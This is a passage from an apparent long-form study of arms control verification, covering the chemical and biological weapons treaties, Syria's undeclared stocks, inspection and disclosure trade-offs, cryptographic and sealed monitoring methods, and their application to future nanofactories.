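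Gaps in national law and late funding weaken the Chemical Weapons Convention in practice. Sixty-two members have no law that puts the treaty fully into effect, and without one a government may not be able to make companies report. Late contributions also forced the OPCW to spend its entire reserve in October 2025, and even a full reserve lasts only about five weeks.

Dedicated weapons plants have become rare, and a state that wanted to rebuild one would have to hide it or disguise it as a civilian plant.

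### What Syria left out

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, and under the threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, 27 production plants and 26 locations. Ships took the chemicals abroad for destruction in 2014, and inspectors later verified that all 27 plants had been destroyed.

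Syria's declaration was false. From 2014, inspectors found gaps in it by comparing documents, samples and interviews, and eventually raised 26 issues with the government. In *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the OPCW counts 7 as resolved and 19 as open, and some of the open ones concern large quantities of agents and munitions. The OPCW also has information on more than 100 further locations that may have belonged to the programme.

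Access improved only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including the type used in the Ghouta attack, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June the new government amended Syria's declaration to add a production plant, two storage sites and munitions, as its foreign minister said in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*.

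The matter was still unresolved in late 2026. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could secure them. In November 2026 SANA, Syria's state news agency, quoted the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, as saying a team had just identified more equipment probably connected with making or using the weapons.

The inspectors' methods worked better in Syria than the response to what they found. They knew within about a year that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not enter undeclared sites without the government's consent, and the government went on using chemical weapons. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time they had punished any member this way. The suspension did Assad very little harm, so Iklé's complaint about violations that carry no real penalty applies to Syria almost unchanged. Members restored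 the voting rights on 9 July 2026. AP (2026) describes this as a reward for the new government's cooperation, since Syria had not completed the measures that the original decision required.

### Small quantities and police chemicals

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents in the later Cold War. In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, in Salisbury in England, a Novichok poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that summer after contact with the same substance. In 2020 doctors in Germany found a related poison in the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

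The British government blames Russia for all of this. In November 2026, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* added that epibatidine, a toxin known from poisonous frogs, very probably killed Navalny in prison in 2024. Russia's representative dismissed such charges as unsubstantiated and "exotic" in TASS's *Kiev's use of chemicals, West's anti-Russian campaign*.

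An assassin needs only a small laboratory batch, which neither production limits nor industry inspections are likely to catch. The schedules also did not list the substance that the OPCW found in Navalny's samples in 2020. It resembled the groups of Novichok-type agents that members had added in 2019, the first change to the lists since 1993, but was not among them. It was still a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion.

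Riot control agents such as tear gas are another gap. Police may use them, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. Members must declare which ones they hold, but the OPCW has no right to inspect the stocks regularly. Factories may legally make tear gas in any amount, so a breach becomes visible only when someone uses it. OPCW laboratories confirmed the tear gas CS in samples that Ukraine had collected near the front line, and Ukraine and Russia accuse each other of using riot control agents.

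### Challenge inspections

The treaty allows challenge inspections to check for undeclared plants. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and must let it into the site, with some restrictions, within 108 hours of landing. Together, these periods give the state about five days, which might be enough to empty a laboratory but is hardly enough to remove the traces of a factory.

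No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the treaty took effect. Governments have preferred milder steps. In 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the poison used in Salisbury, but did not demand an inspection in Russia. In 2025, Benin, Chad and Mauritania used the treaty's clarification procedure to ask Sudan about reports of chemical attacks in its civil war, and the three countries then held talks with Sudan under the supervision of the OPCW's Executive Council. The OPCW cannot start an inquiry into a member on its own authority.

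A government that requests a challenge inspection has to reveal some of what it knows, and may give its opponent a public victory if the inspectors find nothing. The opponent may also respond with a challenge of its own. The longer governments go without requesting a challenge inspection, the more hostile a request looks. The power to request one may still deter some cheating, since a government planning a secret plant cannot be sure that its rivals won't use it. But Syria's government hid a plant for more than a decade without facing a challenge inspection, so an agreement for a new technology would do better to make short-notice visits to undeclared sites routine from the first year.

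### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention also has a general purpose criterion. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Since 1987 members have exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories and vaccine plants, but nobody checks the declarations.

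The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company. Many agents lose their strength in storage, so Soviet planners kept seed cultures (small samples from which to grow more) and a network of plants that could switch to weapons on a wartime order, rather than relying on a large stockpile. Several of these plants made ordinary products in peacetime.

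The best-known plant was at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Ken Alibek, who ran it in the 1980s and later emigrated to the United States, said it could produce about 300 tonnes of dried anthrax in a wartime run of less than a year. In terms of the breakout condition, the Soviet Union had broken the treaty to keep its breakout time down to months, with few finished weapons to find.

Other governments had suspicions but little evidence. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and no international team could investigate on site. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, gave the first detailed account after he defected to Britain in 1989. That same year, Washington and Moscow agreed in Wyoming to exchange data on their chemical stocks. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the biological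 weapons programme in 1992.

That September the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's sites. American and British teams went to several civilian plants in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited plants in the United States and Britain. At Pokrov, east of Moscow, the visitors saw hardened bunkers that made little sense for a vaccine factory. Their hosts denied that the site had a military purpose, and the visitors had no way under the agreement to settle the dispute. Russia wanted equal rights to search American facilities for signs of a hidden programme, and the three governments never agreed on rules for military sites. The visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s, and the main Russian military laboratories stayed closed.

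Negotiators in Geneva had begun work on a protocol that would have given the Biological Weapons Convention an inspectorate. By 2001 the draft ran to some 200 pages and provided for declarations of the most relevant laboratories and plants, visits to a random selection of them, and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat, and that inspectors might learn the secrets of drug companies and biodefence programmes. Supporters thought that imperfect visits were better than none. Both sides could cite the experience in Russia, where visitors had found good grounds for suspicion but no proof.

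No comparable negotiation followed for two decades. In December 2022 members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification among its subjects. They asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and at the latest before the review conference due by 2027. The group has not produced an inspectorate. Much of the effort has gone into more modest ideas, such as a body to advise members on new science. Lopez Conte (2026), in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*, describes meetings on that idea held by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The agenda is also growing. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, wants any new measures to cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as risks that AI makes possible.

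### Tonnes of chemicals and vials of seed

The difference between the two treaties is partly political, but the two industries also differ physically in ways that affect inspectors.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Tonnes of precursors for tonnes of agent | A vial of seed culture |
| What limits output | Supply of precursors and size of reactors | Size of fermenters, the tanks in which microbes grow |
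| Equipment | Often corrosion-resistant, with heavy ventilation and air filters | Much the same as for vaccines, enzymes or animal feed |
| Need for a stockpile | Large, because production takes time | Small, if plants stand ready |
| Meaning of a small shortfall in the accounts | A small amount of agent | Possibly nothing, possibly enough to start production |

A missing kilogram of chemical precursor makes about a kilogram of weapon, but a gram of microbes can grow to a tonne in twenty doublings if the plant has enough tank space and nutrients. A material balance is therefore of little use for biological weapons, because someone can take a speck of culture and grow the rest later. Inspectors would have to examine the fermenters, which set the rate of production, and look for signs of a military purpose, such as bunkers, oversized dryers or machines for filling bombs. Stepnogorsk had some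 of these, but a weapons plant without them would look like a working vaccine plant.

The contrast is weakening. The OPCW warned in 2025 that new techniques make fentanyl and other dangerous synthetic opioids faster, easier and cheaper to produce, and called this a threat to its verification system. Some of these drugs are so potent that even a small plant could make enough to matter.

A new technology could adopt much of the chemical model if making its weapons used up large amounts of a recognisable ingredient. Negotiators could cap the few plants that had no civilian purpose, require the others to report above certain thresholds, and rely on a general purpose criterion for weapons they had not foreseen. The first generation of molecular manufacturing, with its special feedstocks, might fit this pattern. Choosing the ingredients to list would be harder than it was for chemical weapons.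 The Chemical Weapons Convention drew on almost eighty years of experience with poison gas, and states still took more than two decades to make the first addition to its lists.

Mature nanofactories would resemble biological production in that one hidden machine could be used to make many more. Their weapons capacity would also be hard to measure, a problem that the chemical and biological industries already have in a milder form. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines production capacity as the amount of a specific chemical that a plant could make in a year with the process it uses or plans to use, so a pesticide plant has no capacity for nerve agent, however quickly it could switch. This rule is tolerable as long as switching takes months of work and leaves traces. But a nanofactory that could change from making water filters to making drones by loading another file would have a declared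 weapons capacity of zero. A limit on nanofactories would therefore have to measure their capacity to make the most dangerous product they could produce.

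## What inspections reveal, and how disclosure can be limited

Inspectors would have to learn a lot about a nanofactory to judge the most dangerous things it could make, and an enemy could use the same knowledge to bomb or copy it. This is the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also reveal military weaknesses. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider this trade-off the main obstacle to limiting arms.

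The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals who matched each other's weapons could have kept the same balance of power for less. The usual explanation for why they don't agree to do so is that each side expects the other to cheat. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could remove the suspicion by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, and they ask why states so seldom do. Arms control agreements are only relatively rare. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states.

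### A deal between two thresholds

In their model, one state could arm and the other watches it. In each round, the watcher either offers a settlement of their disputes or responds with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm secretly. Secret arming costs money and may fail. The watcher sometimes misses it but never detects it when there is none. A deal spares both sides the cost of weapons and conflict, and the watcher can use part of the saving to reward restraint until it detects cheating.

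A deal with inspections must give the inspecting state a high enough chance of detecting violations to deter them, without revealing so much that it would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. If the least access the inspecting state needs is more than the most the other state can safely give, no deal is possible. If spies and satellites provide enough information on their own, the two sides can make a "closed" deal, which has no inspections.

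Suppose a country would gain $30 billion by cheating undetected and lose $20 billion if caught. Cheating stops being profitable once the chance of detection reaches 60 per cent. Satellites alone provide a 30 per cent chance, so inspections must raise it to at least 60. The talks will fail if any access that raises the chance above 50 per cent also shows inspectors how to destroy the country's air defences. If a better procedure keeps the air defences hidden until the chance reaches 80 per cent, any level between 60 and 80 would work.

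Coe and Vaynman also find that without the trade-off a deal is always possible, even if one state could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. Under perfect monitoring, a state that cheats gains no more than it would by arming with no treaty in force, and both sides save money until it cheats. The breakout condition is stricter because it requires that the other members remain safe, while the model requires only that they be better off than without a deal. The model also assumes that a state can do only a little arming between one observation and the next. A nanofactory that copies itself in 1,000 seconds would therefore require readings every few minutes and a response almost as fast. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman reach similar results for two states that can both arm.

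### Palaces, empty cupboards and missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him from coups that the United States was encouraging. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest demand would endanger the regime. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

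Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. The first claim is more plausible than the second, because the United States already wanted to overthrow Saddam and might have gone to war anyway.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long. Limits on aircraft and land forces were harder to check this way, since civilian factories could switch to military production and conscription could enlarge an army quickly. Inspectors had managed to check such limits in Germany after 1919, and France insisted on inspections in any new agreement, but Britain and the United States resisted them. Britain's stocks of war material had fallen so low that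 the Admiralty considered them tolerable only while other countries didn't know. If France had found out, it might have stopped relying on Britain's 1925 Locarno promise to defend it against Germany.

Britain was hiding a shortage. This motive for secrecy complicates a production limit because a state with few factories may be just as reluctant as a cheating state to have its factories counted.

During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited what they could observe from outside. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 they disagreed only about the number of inspections for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Moscow had offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, the hardest kind to detect from abroad. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but a similar agreement, SALT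 I, succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites.

The INF Treaty needed inspectors because the missiles it banned were mobile. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not tolerate Soviet inspectors in its own factories. It later proposed inspecting one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals' secrecy protected waste and incompetence more than military strength. The trade-off between inspection and secrecy eased partly because politicians changed their minds about it.

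These cases cover almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but the authors chose them. Much of the evidence also consists of what officials said, and an official who dislikes a treaty can always object that inspectors might be spies. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that analysts should consider the politics between adversaries before the technical problem of sharing information. Vaynman later gave politics a larger role, arguing in her book that upheaval inside a rival state makes its intentions less certain, and that an adversary that had expected only cheating may then risk a deal with intensive monitoring.

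### Two properties of a technology

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe proposed that two properties explain the difference. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, on how states develop and deploy it, and on how fast an owner could convert it. Integration is how deeply the technology runs through the economy and the armed forces. If a technology is widely used, an inspector who examines one use may learn about many others.

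| | Niche: few uses | Integrated: many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites: few obstacles to a deal | Warships, combat aircraft, armoured vehicles: deals that rely on intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons: deals possible, often with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970: almost no deals |

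They call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". For technologies in that cell, inspectors need close access to detect a violation, and close access reveals the most information.

To test the claim, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Because some of these changed over time, the list gave 29 cases. They rated each case high or low on both properties and compared the ratings with the record of treaties and failed talks. Five cases fell in the dead zone, and the only agreement among them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

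Satellites are the clearest example of military and civilian technology becoming harder to tell apart. In the 1960s their military and civilian versions looked different and had few uses, and the superpowers agreed to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle included in a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the United States refused, and three rounds of talks failed. A 1984 report by the Reagan administration said that inspections might help, but would reveal too much about American satellites.

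Some of the ratings are open to argument. Vaynman and Volpe treat chemical weapons as niche because few military units used them, although the chemical industry supplies most of the economy. They place modern biotechnology among the integrated technologies, although its weapons also had narrow military uses. If they had treated the two alike, the Chemical Weapons Convention could have counted as a successful treaty in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe attribute SALT I to missile silos that no longer looked like the launch pads of space rockets, while Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better satellites. Both changes happened in the same years, so we can't tell from the treaty which mattered more.

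The study also excludes general means of production, such as industrial manufacturing techniques. The authors expect that most of the excluded technologies would be both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. The study covers plants that make fissile material under nuclear technology, but it does not otherwise test limits on factories.

### Where molecular manufacturing would fall

A mature nanofactory belongs in the dead zone. Its owner could switch it from civilian to military products by loading another file, and if it worked as its proponents expect, most industries and armed forces would depend on it.

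The early machines that Gubrud describes, which need special materials and facilities, might be easier to inspect because they would probably have few uses. Their military and civilian uses would still be hard to tell apart, but the same is true of nuclear technology, and governments have accepted inspectors at nuclear plants partly because inspections there reveal little about the rest of the armed forces. If molecular manufacturing followed the same path as satellites, it would become harder to inspect as it spread. This is a reason to agree on access early, before industry and the armed forces have secrets wherever the machines are used.

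Governments could also make nanofactories easier to distinguish by banning general-purpose ones. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1930s could similarly have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could then have checked compliance, since any vehicle plant would have been a violation, but the economic cost would have been enormous. Banning general-purpose nanofactories would cost less if governments did it before other industries relied on them. Allowing restricted machines could also preserve some of the benefits.

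### Counting factories or counting weapons

Inspecting factories can be less intrusive than inspecting weapons. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are large, slow and few, whereas a small team could assemble bombs at any of many military bases and pass off its trials as ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors verifying a ban on assembly would need to enter those bases, where other military secrets are kept. The 2015 agreement with Iran took the less intrusive approach. It provided for close monitoring of centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

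The INF negotiators worried about inspections of production plants because permitted missiles were made on the same lines as banned ones. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a civilian drone factory, where inspectors looking for armed drones would also see how many military drones of every kind the country could build in a war. An enemy could use that information to choose targets, and competitors could use any designs the inspectors saw. The problem is worse for a production limit, because inspectors would be there to measure capacity. However, they may only need to know that capacity is below the ceiling, not the exact figure.

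### Managed access

Under managed access, the inspected state lets the inspectors in but restricts what they can see. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows this during challenge inspections. The state may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and have the inspectors pick rooms at random instead of visiting them all. If it hides something, it must try to show in another way that the hidden object is unrelated to a violation.

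Inspecting a random sample of machines can reveal a lot about compliance while disclosing little else. Suppose a hall contains 200 restricted nanofactories and the owner has secretly altered ten. Inspectors who open 20 at random have a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. After three visits, with a fresh random choice each time, the chance is 96 per cent, and the inspectors still haven't opened most of the machines.

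Inspectors have to trust that the covers hide only legitimate secrets and that the owner has not moved the altered machines to another building. The owner has to trust the inspectors too, because, as Vaynman (2021) points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a host can control where inspectors walk but not where they look, and cannot check what they remember. Inspectors might even learn something from the dust on their shoes. The host lacks what she calls "demonstrable control", the ability to limit what an observer collects and to prove that the limit held.

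### Measurements that return only yes or no

An instrument can reveal less than a human inspector would notice. An information barrier, a set of electronics between a detector and its display, withholds the raw data and shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The INF sensor worked on the same principle. For a production limit, a meter might show only whether a plant had used more than an agreed amount of electricity that month.

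Zero-knowledge proofs let inspectors confirm that two objects match without learning what either looks like. One design for nuclear warheads sends neutrons through a warhead known to be genuine, then through the one under test, and counts the neutrons that reach each detector. Beforehand, the owner secretly preloads every detector with enough counts to bring the total for a genuine warhead to the same figure, say 1,000, so a detector that 300 neutrons would reach starts at 700. If the warheads match, inspectors see about 1,000 everywhere and learn nothing about the design. Inspectors also choose at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead. An owner who prepared a special set for a fake would have a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in one round, but only about 3 per cent over five.

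The method requires a genuine warhead for comparison and counters that neither side has rigged. It would be hard to apply to nanofactories, because a neutron image is far too coarse to show a change in a molecular mechanism. Yes-or-no answers can also reveal too much. If inspectors may choose a new threshold each time, ten questions are enough to narrow a plant's capacity to about a thousandth of the possible range, so the treaty would have to fix the threshold. If the light turns red by mistake, the owner may be unable to prove compliance without releasing the data the barrier was meant to protect.

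### Sealed monitoring equipment

Equipment left on site, such as the cameras and seals that nuclear inspectors use, can monitor continuously. A fixed camera gives the host more control than a human visitor does, since the two sides can agree on its direction and resolution before they seal the housing. A seal shows whether anyone has opened the housing, but not whether the equipment inside had already been tampered with when it was sealed. The host may suspect that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors may suspect that the host has rigged the camera to replay old images.

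One remedy is to build spare units. Suppose the host supplies ten identical cameras, and the inspectors pick one to install and five to take apart at home. A host that rigs all ten is certain to be caught. Its best chance is to rig one and hope the inspectors install it, which they will do one time in ten. The inspectors cannot take home a camera that has already recorded secrets, so they have to do the check before recording starts. Sealed equipment works only as long as the host leaves it in place, and Iran removed the nuclear agency's cameras in 2022.

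### Structured transparency

Managed access, yes-or-no instruments and seals each control one flow of information. Structured transparency is a more general framework for designing such flows. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes the aim as settling who should know what, when they should know it and what they may do with it. The framework comes from work on personal data, including *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), and *Syft 0.5* (2021), which presents software for the purpose, lists its parts. A treaty that capped the electricity used by all of a country's nanofactories could apply them as follows:

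- Input verification: sealed meters sign their readings, so nobody can substitute false ones.
- Input privacy: encryption lets a computer add up the readings without its operators seeing them.
- Output verification: each government can check that the computer ran the agreed program.
- Output privacy: the answer gives only the total's position above or below the ceiling, which does not expose any single plant.
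- Flow governance: nobody can change the question unless both governments consent.

Drexler's *Security without dystopia* (2024) applies structured transparency to security. The tools include redaction, limits on how often questions can be asked and which ones are allowed, and AI that searches data for particular threats. States could use them to give each other evidence about their military capabilities without granting general access. Drexler accepts that the computing would be complex and that reliability and trust remain difficult.

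In the 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler envisages states deploying very large numbers of precisely constrained weapons rather than limiting production. They would verify the constraints, so that each state could defend itself without threatening the others. Inspectors would not need to count weapons or factories, because they would check only what the weapons can do. But the owner must be unable to remove the constraint after the check, and nanofactories would make it easy to build unconstrained replacements.

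The mathematics that protects meter readings cannot reveal a factory that has no meter. In the electricity example, a government could connect its declared plants, pass every test and run an undeclared plant elsewhere. Inspectors would still need satellites, tips from informants and the right to visit unexpected places.

### Better sensors and better spies

Vaynman warns that improved monitoring technology can make agreements harder to reach. A drone circling a weapons site could follow mobile missiles better than a visiting inspector, but it could also change course and photograph something else. To prove that it had not, the drone's owner would have to reveal how it works. Hosts also used to know roughly which details were sensitive, but if an adversary's AI can combine thousands of harmless-looking details into a useful picture, they can no longer tell what is safe to show. Vaynman suggests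 that cameras and human eyes may remain the standard tools because both sides understand what these tools can collect.

The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over one another's territory using only agreed sensors and observable flight paths. Some American politicians still complained that Russia was learning about critical infrastructure from the flights, and the United States left the treaty in November 2020.

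One reply to Vaynman's argument, which she partly makes herself, is that satellites photograph other countries whether or not a treaty exists, so using the pictures to check compliance exposes nothing new. Cheap commercial satellites also help, because a government can publish their images as evidence without revealing its own spying methods. By April 2021 nearly 1,000 very small satellites were in operation, and companies and universities owned about 80 per cent of them. Vaynman recommends that rivals work together from the start to develop monitoring tools that have to operate inside a country, so that each side knows what the tools can record.

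The reply is stronger for large plants, which satellites can spot by their power lines and waste heat, than for a desktop nanofactory inside an ordinary building. Jointly built instruments could help with the desktop machine if its owner has declared it. Vaynman's closest example is the 3-D printer, which works from digital files and often contains sensors that record each step. A manufacturer could show inspectors those records instead of the workshop, and a nanofactory could keep similar ones. The records would cover only what the machine had made so far, so inspectors could use them to verify a limit on output more easily than a limit on capacity.

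## Voluntary transparency and monitoring agreements

Governments can exchange production records or admit visitors without a treaty. A government could publish the number of machines its factories hold, invite foreign specialists to see them, let a rival's inspectors rehearse an inspection, or announce that it has stopped making a weapon or a critical ingredient. Two governments could also set up a channel to notify each other of each new factory, much as Washington and Moscow have agreed since 1988 to warn each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range missile.

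Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, finds that informal measures are quicker to negotiate than treaties, need no ratification, cost less and are easier to change when a technology develops unexpectedly. Bugos (2023), in *Arms Control Tomorrow*, thinks governments could take such steps within about five years, while more formal agreements might need ten or more. Her early steps include agreeing on definitions. This would matter for factories, because two states cannot compare their figures until they agree on what counts as one machine.

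A monitoring agreement can also be legally binding without setting limits. Péczeli describes a proposal by Linton Brooks, a former head of the US nuclear weapons agency, for a treaty on missile defences. The United States and Russia would exchange their plans for deploying interceptors over, say, ten years, update them annually and give perhaps three years' notice of any change, but the treaty would not cap the number of interceptors. States could exchange plans for new factories in the same way, though it would be hard to give three years' notice of changes at a plant that could double its capacity every month.

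### When openness is convincing

A promise of peaceful intent requires no sacrifice, so a state that means to cheat will make it too. In the early 2000s the political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a theory of reassurance to address this problem, using the end of the Cold War as a main case. In this theory, a state that wants others to trust it should make a sacrifice that it can accept but that a state planning to cheat would find too great.

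Suppose a government is deciding whether to open its only drone factory to foreign visitors. If its rivals come to trust it, an honest government saves $5 billion on defence. A cheating government would gain $8 billion, because its rivals would also react late to its build-up. The visits cost the honest government $1 billion in lost secrets, but they would cost the cheating one $10 billion, because it would have to build a second factory for its secret work. Only the honest government therefore gains by opening its factory. If the second factory cost only $3 billion, the cheating government would open the first one too, and its rivals could not tell from the visits whether it was honest.

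Most real steps are ones that some cheats would take and others would not. An observer can weigh them with Bayes' rule:

**odds of honesty after the step = odds before × (chance that an honest state takes the step / chance that a cheat takes it)**

Suppose a state is equally likely to be honest or cheating. If an honest state has a 90 per cent chance of taking a transparency step and a cheat has a 30 per cent chance, taking the step raises the probability that the state is honest to 75 per cent. If the cheat's chance is 85 per cent, the probability rises only to 51 per cent. A second, equally convincing step would raise the probability from 75 to 90 per cent, but only if it tested something new, because a cheat with one good hiding place might be able to take both steps without being exposed.

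The step must also be safe for an honest state if its rivals do nothing in return. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that governments announce a series of small concessions and invite the other side to match them. Small steps limit the possible loss, but a dishonest state can imitate them more easily.

Scrapping factories is normally convincing evidence of restraint because replacing them takes years. But if Drexler's estimate for mature nanofactories is right, a state could scrap nine-tenths of its nanofactories and rebuild them within an hour. Letting foreign monitors stay beside the remaining machines would then be more convincing than scrapping the others.

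### Early records as a baseline

Openness can also help inspectors who arrive years later, because they need a starting count. In 1996 the US Energy Department published a history of the plutonium its plants had made and used since the 1940s. The records and the measured stock differed by 2.8 tonnes, which is 350 times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kg. Much of the difference probably came from poor early measurements and material left in pipes, but nobody could go back and redo those measurements.

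Suppose a state publishes its production figures from the start. It reports 10 new machines in the first year, 15 in the second and 20 in the third, and scraps five. Inspectors who arrive under a later treaty should find 40, and they can compare each year's figure with serial numbers, electricity bills and suppliers' deliveries. If the state hid three machines in the first year, it would have had to make all these records match the false figure before it knew which records inspectors would ask for.

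If some baseline figures are too sensitive to publish, the state could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the records. Nobody can reconstruct the records from the code, but if the state later hands over an altered file, the code will not match. The hash cannot show that the original file was accurate.

### The Wyoming memorandum

On 23 September 1989 the American secretary of state, James Baker, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum on chemical weapons at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. They wanted to help complete negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention. *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996), a fact sheet from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a data exchange and trial inspections in two phases.

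In the first phase, which was over by February 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged general data and visited military and civilian sites chosen by the host. They had already exchanged figures on their declared stockpiles in December 1989, according to a 1990 statement published by The American Presidency Project. The U.S. Department of Defense's draft for this phase, *Phase I Data Pertaining to the Memorandum of Understanding*, lists agents such as sarin, VX and mustard. The draft was classified secret but could be released to the Soviet Union, which shows that governments can share weapons data with a rival without making it public.

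The second phase took place in 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up. Russia and the United States exchanged detailed data by June, and each could then carry out five inspections: two routine inspections, one trial challenge inspection and two actual challenge inspections. The visiting side chose the sites from a list the host had declared, so even a challenge inspection could not reach a hidden plant. American officials considered the Russian data incomplete. In 1992 the chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed that his country had been developing the Novichok agents during the same years.

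In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. Its preamble, on the FAS website, says they did not want to wait for the global treaty, but the agreement never took effect. The global treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, took effect in April 1997. Negotiators had finished its text in 1992, so only the first phase of the Wyoming experiment could have influenced it. The second phase came in time to help prepare for inspections, and FAS's *Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding (Wyoming MOU)* credits the experiment with giving American inspectors valuable experience.

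### Halting fissile production

The United States made its last highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and its last plutonium for them in 1988. President George H. W. Bush announced in July 1992 that it would not resume production. Mikhail Gorbachev had said in April 1989 that the Soviet Union would stop making highly enriched uranium for weapons that year. Russia stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1994, though three reactors that also heated Siberian towns kept producing plutonium, the last until 2010. Britain announced a halt in 1995 and France in 1996. China seems to have stopped around 1990 but has never formally said so.

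These governments had more material than they needed, so they gave up little by stopping production, and doing so was weak evidence of restraint. France went further and began dismantling its military enrichment and reprocessing plants, at a cost of several billion euros. In 2008 and 2009 it showed the plants to foreign diplomats, experts and journalists, who could see that they would not run again.

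No international inspectorate specifically checks the halts. Satellites can detect the heat of a large production reactor, but enrichment is harder to detect. In 1997, the United States and Russia made a limited binding agreement to let each other's inspectors visit closed plutonium reactors. The general treaty meant to make the halts permanent still does not exist.

Also in 1997, nine countries agreed on guidelines for managing plutonium: Belgium, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. The guidelines cover civilian plutonium and any that a government no longer needs for defence. Each country publishes its year-end holdings through the IAEA, excluding plutonium in weapons. The figures separate plutonium in storage, in fuel factories and in finished fuel, and include an estimate of the plutonium in used reactor fuel.

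Countries round their stocks of separated plutonium to the nearest 100 kg, except for very small stocks. An honestly reported figure can therefore be off by up to 50 kg, or about six significant quantities. The guidelines do not provide for inspections, though the IAEA or the European Union's nuclear inspectors check some of the same plants under other agreements. China published its last figure, 40.9 kg, for the end of 2016, when it was expanding its reprocessing industry and preparing to build fast reactors that could produce much more plutonium.

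### The withdrawals of 1991

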